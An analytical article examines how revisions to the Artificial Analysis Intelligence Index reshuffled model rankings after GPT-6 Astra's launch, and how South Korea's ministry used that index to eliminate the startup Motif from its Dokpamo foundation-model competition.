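According to Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, when GPT-6 Astra came out, NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, said that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a generational leap. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored 61 and cost much less per task. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which had come out the day before, also scored higher than Astra.

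Seo put Astra joint fifth among 202 models, while Artificial Analysis' own page, *GPT-6 Astra (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, put it eighth. Both can be right if Astra and at least three others had a rounded score of 61 and the firm ordered them by their unrounded scores.

On 4 September the firm released version 4.2, which added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, removed GPQA Diamond and changed most of the other weights. Fable 5.1 still led, but Astra was now second, four points ahead of Sol. Three days later, under version 4.3, Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53. Astra had closed a five-point gap with Fable 5.1 in four days, although neither model had changed.

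### Where the gain came from

Artificial Analysis reported how Astra and Sol differed on most of the components, and it publishes the weights, including in its announcement of version 4.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Multiplying each difference by its weight gives each test's contribution to Astra's lead over Sol. Two of the tests use ratings, which the firm divides by 2,000, so a difference of 80 rating points counts as 4 points out of 100. The table uses 2.5 for three other tests, on which the firm reported drops of two to three points.

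| Component | Astra minus Sol | Weight in 4.1.1 | Contribution | Weight in 4.2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, not guessing wrongly | +41 | 4% | +1.64 | 5% | +2.05 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | +4 | 8% | +0.32 | 10% | +0.40 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +6 | 12% | +0.72 | 10% | +0.60 |
| GDPval-AA | −4 | 20% | −0.80 | 10% | −0.40 |
| τ³-Banking | −2.5 | 14% | −0.35 | 5% | −0.13 |
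| SciCode | −2.5 | 8% | −0.20 | 10% | −0.25 |
| AA-LCR | −2.5 | 6% | −0.15 | 5% | −0.13 |
| AA-Briefcase | +4.25 | – | – | 15% | +0.64 |
| GDP.pdf | +5 | – | – | 10% | +0.50 |
| Sum of these | | 72% | +1.2 | 80% | +3.3 |

Astra's lead went from zero to four points in the published scores. The rest of the difference comes from rounding, from grading changes the firm made at the same time, and from Terminal-Bench, CritPt and GPQA Diamond, for which it gave no comparison.

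Astra's lead on the listed components grew by 2.1 points. The two new tests added 1.1 points, and halving the weight of GDPval-AA, on which Astra's rating was about 80 points below Sol's, added 0.4. When it didn't know a fact, Astra guessed wrongly 51% of the time, compared with 92% for Sol. That difference was so large that raising the measure's weight by one percentage point added another 0.4.

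If the firm had dropped both new tests from version 4.2 and scaled up the rest, Astra's lead on the listed components would still have been 2.9 points. The new weights for the old tests would therefore have produced most of the increase on their own.

The new tests matter more for how Astra passed Muse Spark 1.3. Astra led GDP.pdf with 33.2%, followed by Sol with 28.2% and Fable 5.1 with 26.2%, so Muse Spark scored at most 26.2%. Astra's lead over it was therefore at least seven points, worth at least 0.7 points on the index. Astra also beat Muse Spark on AA-Briefcase, the component with the largest new weight. Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored higher than both, so that test helped Anthropic more than OpenAI.

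GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase both test office work, but Astra scored about 80 rating points below Sol on GDPval-AA and about 80 above it on AA-Briefcase. Moving ten percentage points of weight from GDPval-AA to AA-Briefcase adds about 0.8 points to Astra's overall lead. An editor who considers the tests interchangeable could make that change without expecting it to affect the order.

### Was the revision a reaction?

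The firm published Astra's AA-Briefcase result on 3 September and began counting the test on 4 September. Whoever made the final decision on the 15% weight could have known which models would gain from it.

Critics had already attacked the old index. Seo reports that on the day of the launch a Reddit user wondered how far anyone could trust a benchmark that scored Astra and Sol equally. The technology site The Decoder wrote that existing benchmarks had missed Astra's real progress. Those critics presumably welcomed the new order, but a sceptic could ask whether the firm changed its index because a famous model had scored lower than expected. If an editor revises an index whenever the results look wrong, it can only confirm what people already believe. Nate Silver warned of this danger in case-by-case decisions when FiveThirtyEight threatened to ban a pollster.

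Frequent revision also makes scores harder to interpret. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick thinks the index is good enough for rough comparisons but unsuitable for following trends, and finds it unclear what a given gap in scores means (Lee Seung-hyun, 2026, *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*).

Artificial Analysis had said in its announcement that it had planned the changes for months and held back updates for stability. Its co-founder George Cameron defended the revision more fully ten days later in Seoul, after an event at LG's research campus. In Jang Yu-mi's *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"* (2026), he said that the revision was not a response to any particular event. He added that the firm listens to AI companies and users but applies the same benchmarks to every model and doesn't adjust its method for any of them. In his view, scores and rankings naturally change as models learn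 to do new things.

Using one method for all models prevents the firm from grading one company's answers more generously than another's. The firm could still choose the method because of who gains from it, since a new weight applied to every model can help one company most.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a revision on any day from 2 to 4 September would have come one day after a major release. The firm published its results for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, for Muse Spark 1.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, and for Astra on 3 September.

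Dated drafts would settle the question better. If an August draft already gave AA-Briefcase 15% and GDP.pdf 10% and halved the weight of GDPval-AA, the firm chose the new mix before it published Astra's scores. The date it first tested Astra would matter too, because testers often get access before a launch. If the weights changed between that date and 4 September, the firm would need to explain why. It could also publish the other sets of weights it considered, with the top ten models' scores under each. If Astra was second under nearly all of them, the choice hardly affected its rank.

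Results from other testers can show whether the new order was more accurate. Lee reported that Epoch AI's index, which draws on a different pool of tests, had Astra first with 166 and Sol at 162. But the French technology magazine LeMagIT (2026) reported that neither Artificial Analysis nor Vals AI had found a major advance in Astra. Even if version 4.2 did rank Astra more accurately, that would be weak evidence of the firm's motive, because it could have made the change after months of planning or in response to complaints.

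### Open models fall behind in version 5

The October revision widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, which matters to governments and companies that want to run models on their own computers. The gap was 3 points under version 4.3 and, according to Artificial Analysis, 12 points under version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 46.

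Most of those 12 points come from four tests that the firm had just added or replaced. Opus 5.5 was 25 points ahead of Kimi on Terminal-Bench-Science, 31 ahead on HLE-Diamond and 16 ahead on the hard CritPt problems. It was at least 18 points ahead on FrontierCode, where it scored 46% and the best open-weight model, from DeepSeek, scored 28%. The four weighted gaps add up to at least 11 points. Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode, the two tests that were entirely new to the index, account for more than half of the total. On the other five tests, Opus's advantages and Kimi's nearly cancel out, partly because Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

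One possible explanation is that developers of open models had trained on the old index's public questions and lost that advantage on the private tests. Epoch AI suspects that such developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others. But private questions can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi was further behind on the two tests with public questions (31 and 25 points) than on CritPt (16). Its gap on FrontierCode was at least 18. HLE-Diamond is a refined edition of an exam whose questions had been public for well over a year, so training on them should have narrowed the gap there. The simpler explanation is that the new tests are harder and leave more room for the best models to pull ahead.

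The size of the gap also depends on which models count as open. Moonshot AI had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights when Artificial Analysis published version 5. Among models that people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored highest, with 32 points each. Counting only those models as open, the gap was 26 points, more than twice as large. The top scores have since risen. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second behind Claude Fable 5.2, with five points more than GPT-6 Astra.

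### South Korea's national competition

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT used the same index to decide which companies should get public resources in a competition called Dokpamo, short for "independent AI foundation model" in Korean. Five teams entered the first round, and LG AI Research came first on all three benchmark assessments, according to Digital Today. Motif Technologies, a startup, joined for the second round through extra recruitment and competed with LG, SK Telecom and another startup, Upstage, for three places. Each winner would get the use of about 1,000 NVIDIA B200 chips, which cost about 40 billion won per team to lease.

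The second round was worth 100 points:

- 40 for benchmarks: 25 for the Intelligence Index and 15 for tests from the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body, in areas such as mathematics, safety and the Korean language
- 35 for ten outside experts, who judged each team's technology, results, plans and expected impact
- 25 for users: 15 for 49 heads of AI startups and 10 for 185 members of the public

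*Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives index scores of 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Motif also led on six of the nine benchmarks in the index, according to *Motif Ranks First in ‘AA’ Category in Dokpamo’s Second Evaluation* (Kim, 2026). LG, which had the best benchmark results in the first round, came last on the index in the second, but both its model and the tests had changed.

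On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif. Nine days later it published the totals, which were 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif. The averages and highest scores below come from Seo's *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (2026).

| Part | Maximum | Motif | Average of the four teams | Highest | Motif against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 25 | 11.9 | 9.48 | 11.9 (Motif) | +2.42 |
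| NIA benchmarks | 15 | 12.7 | 13.05 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | −0.35 |
| Experts | 35 | 27.1 | 28.75 | 29.5 (LG) | −1.65 |
| Heads of AI startups | 15 | 8.4 | 10.53 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | −2.13 |
| Public | 10 | 5.7 | 7.03 | 7.6 (LG) | −1.33 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 68.83 | 70.6 (SK Telecom) | −3.03 |

Motif came last in every part except the index. It scored almost 3.5 points below the average team on the two user panels combined, which was more than it had gained from the index.

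### Would other rules have saved Motif?

Han and Kim pointed out that Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index shrank to four points in the ministry's total. In *National AI Team Fails at ‘Point Allocation Design’*, Kim (2026) criticised the ministry for designing the points badly. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University defended the ministry, arguing that shrinking the gap was a sensible correction because nobody knows exactly what a gap on the index means.

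At a weight of 25%, a 16-point gap on the index is worth four points. Even so, the index separated the teams more than any other part did. The experts could give up to 35 points, but the highest and lowest totals they gave were only 2.4 points apart. A part in which all teams get similar marks has little effect on the order, however many points it is worth.

In a leave-one-out test, Motif would still have come last without the experts' scores, but without the two user panels it would have finished ahead of LG and stayed in the competition. Motif would have had 51.7 of the remaining 75 points, and LG at most 50.9. LG got 7.6 points from the public and at least 10.5 from the startup heads, a minimum that follows from the four-team average and SK Telecom's top score of 11.6. The result fits what the vice minister, Ryu Je-myeong, said at the time, that Motif had strong technology but did less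 well on usability.

A higher weight for the index could also have changed the result. Outside the index, Motif got 72% of the available points and LG 82%, a difference of 9.8 percentage points. If the index has a weight of w and the other parts keep their proportions:

Motif's lead over LG = 16·w − 9.8·(1 − w)

The two teams tie when w is about 38%. For Motif to come first overall, the index would have needed a little over 47% of the weight. Lee Seung-hyun considers 20 to 30% reasonable for an outside index, so Motif would have lost under any weight in that range.

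The conversion from index score to points mattered as much as the weight. The ministry divided each score by four, so a team needed 100 on the index to get all 25 points. No model was close to that, and Claude Opus 5 had 63 in early August. The next table changes only the index score needed for all 25 points.

| Rule for the 25 index points | Motif | Upstage | SK Telecom | LG | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
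| Full marks for 100 (the ministry's rule) | 65.8 | 69.9 | 70.6 | 69.0 | Motif |
| Full marks for 63, Claude Opus 5's score | 72.6 | 75.3 | 75.7 | 73.6 | Motif |
| Full marks for the best entrant | 78.9 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 77.7 | LG |
| Best entrant gets 25, weakest gets 0 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 68.1 | 61.3 | LG |

If the scoring had given the best entrant full marks, Motif would have stayed in and LG would have been eliminated. Under min–max normalisation, Motif would have won by almost nine points.

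The ministry's rule is still easier to defend than the two that would have saved Motif because, unlike them, it bases a team's points only on its own score and not on who else enters. It would also be unfair to stretch the index scores over the full range while leaving the experts' marks bunched together. If the ministry had stretched every part in the same way, Motif would again have come last, with 25 points from the index and none from the other parts. LG would have had at least 45 points for ranking first with the experts and the public.

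The distribution of points was public before the ministry announced the result, so Motif could not say that the ministry had chosen the weights after seeing who came last. But Han and Kim questioned whether the ministry had shared enough of its formula with the teams. Lee Seung-hyun thinks the ministry handled the procedure badly. The ministry explained afterwards that it had adjusted its criteria because the technology was changing so fast, and he argues that entrants can easily see such an after-the-fact explanation as an abuse of discretion. He also objects to letting written assessments by ten experts decide 35 points, because the sample is small and outsiders can't reproduce the judgments. He would keep the usability assessment but base it on how often models complete set tasks.

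### The "benchmaxxing" dispute

Some Koreans suspected that Motif's 47 points came from "benchmaxxing", or training a model to do well on particular benchmarks instead of improving it in general. According to Lee Seung-hyun, Motif had bought a dataset related to the index. The company said it had done no special training to raise its score, and nobody confirmed any cheating. Kim (2026) reports in *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif’s Elimination* that the ministry didn't consider the dispute, and that its review found no sign that the model had memorised answers or been fitted too closely to the tests.

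Motif at first accepted its elimination. It changed its mind after media reports described its model as strong only on the index, according to the news site mt.co.kr (2026). On 27 August, Financial News' *Motif, despite ranking first in AAII, was eliminated* (2026) reported that the company had filed a formal complaint and wanted the ministry to disclose and review the results. The ministry published the detailed scores that evening.

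Low marks from users don't prove benchmaxxing. The Intelligence Index is an English-language test, while South Koreans judged the models for their own use. Motif may have been better at coding and office tasks in English than at helping Koreans in Korean. The NIA benchmarks, which include Korean, are weak evidence for this, because Motif came last on them but was only 0.35 points below the average.

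Artificial Analysis could test the suspicion by running all four models on the private components of version 5. Held-out tests made up only 18% of the weight in the version the ministry used, so a team that had trained on the public questions could have gained on most of the index. If Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage disappeared on the private tests, that would support the accusation. If the lead remained, leaked questions could not explain it, though training aimed at the general style of such tasks still might.

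### The third round

The ministry said the third round would go ahead as scheduled and reduce the three remaining teams to two. It was also considering concentrating resources on one model that could compete with the world's best, instead of supporting several competing teams. Officials mentioned a joint company formed by several firms or a project led by a single firm.

Astra's score renewed doubts in South Korea about the index. Seo reported on 7 September that some people wanted the ministry to reconsider how it would use the index in the third round. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University warned against relying too heavily on benchmarks, because their scores will always differ from how well models work in practice.

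If the ministry uses the index again, it will also have to choose a version. Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.1.1 17 days after the ministry eliminated Motif, and by the end of October it had removed GDPval-AA and raised the held-out share to 60%. If the ministry names a version in advance, it may have to pay for tests that the firm has retired. If it accepts whichever version is current, the teams will train for months without knowing what the index will measure.
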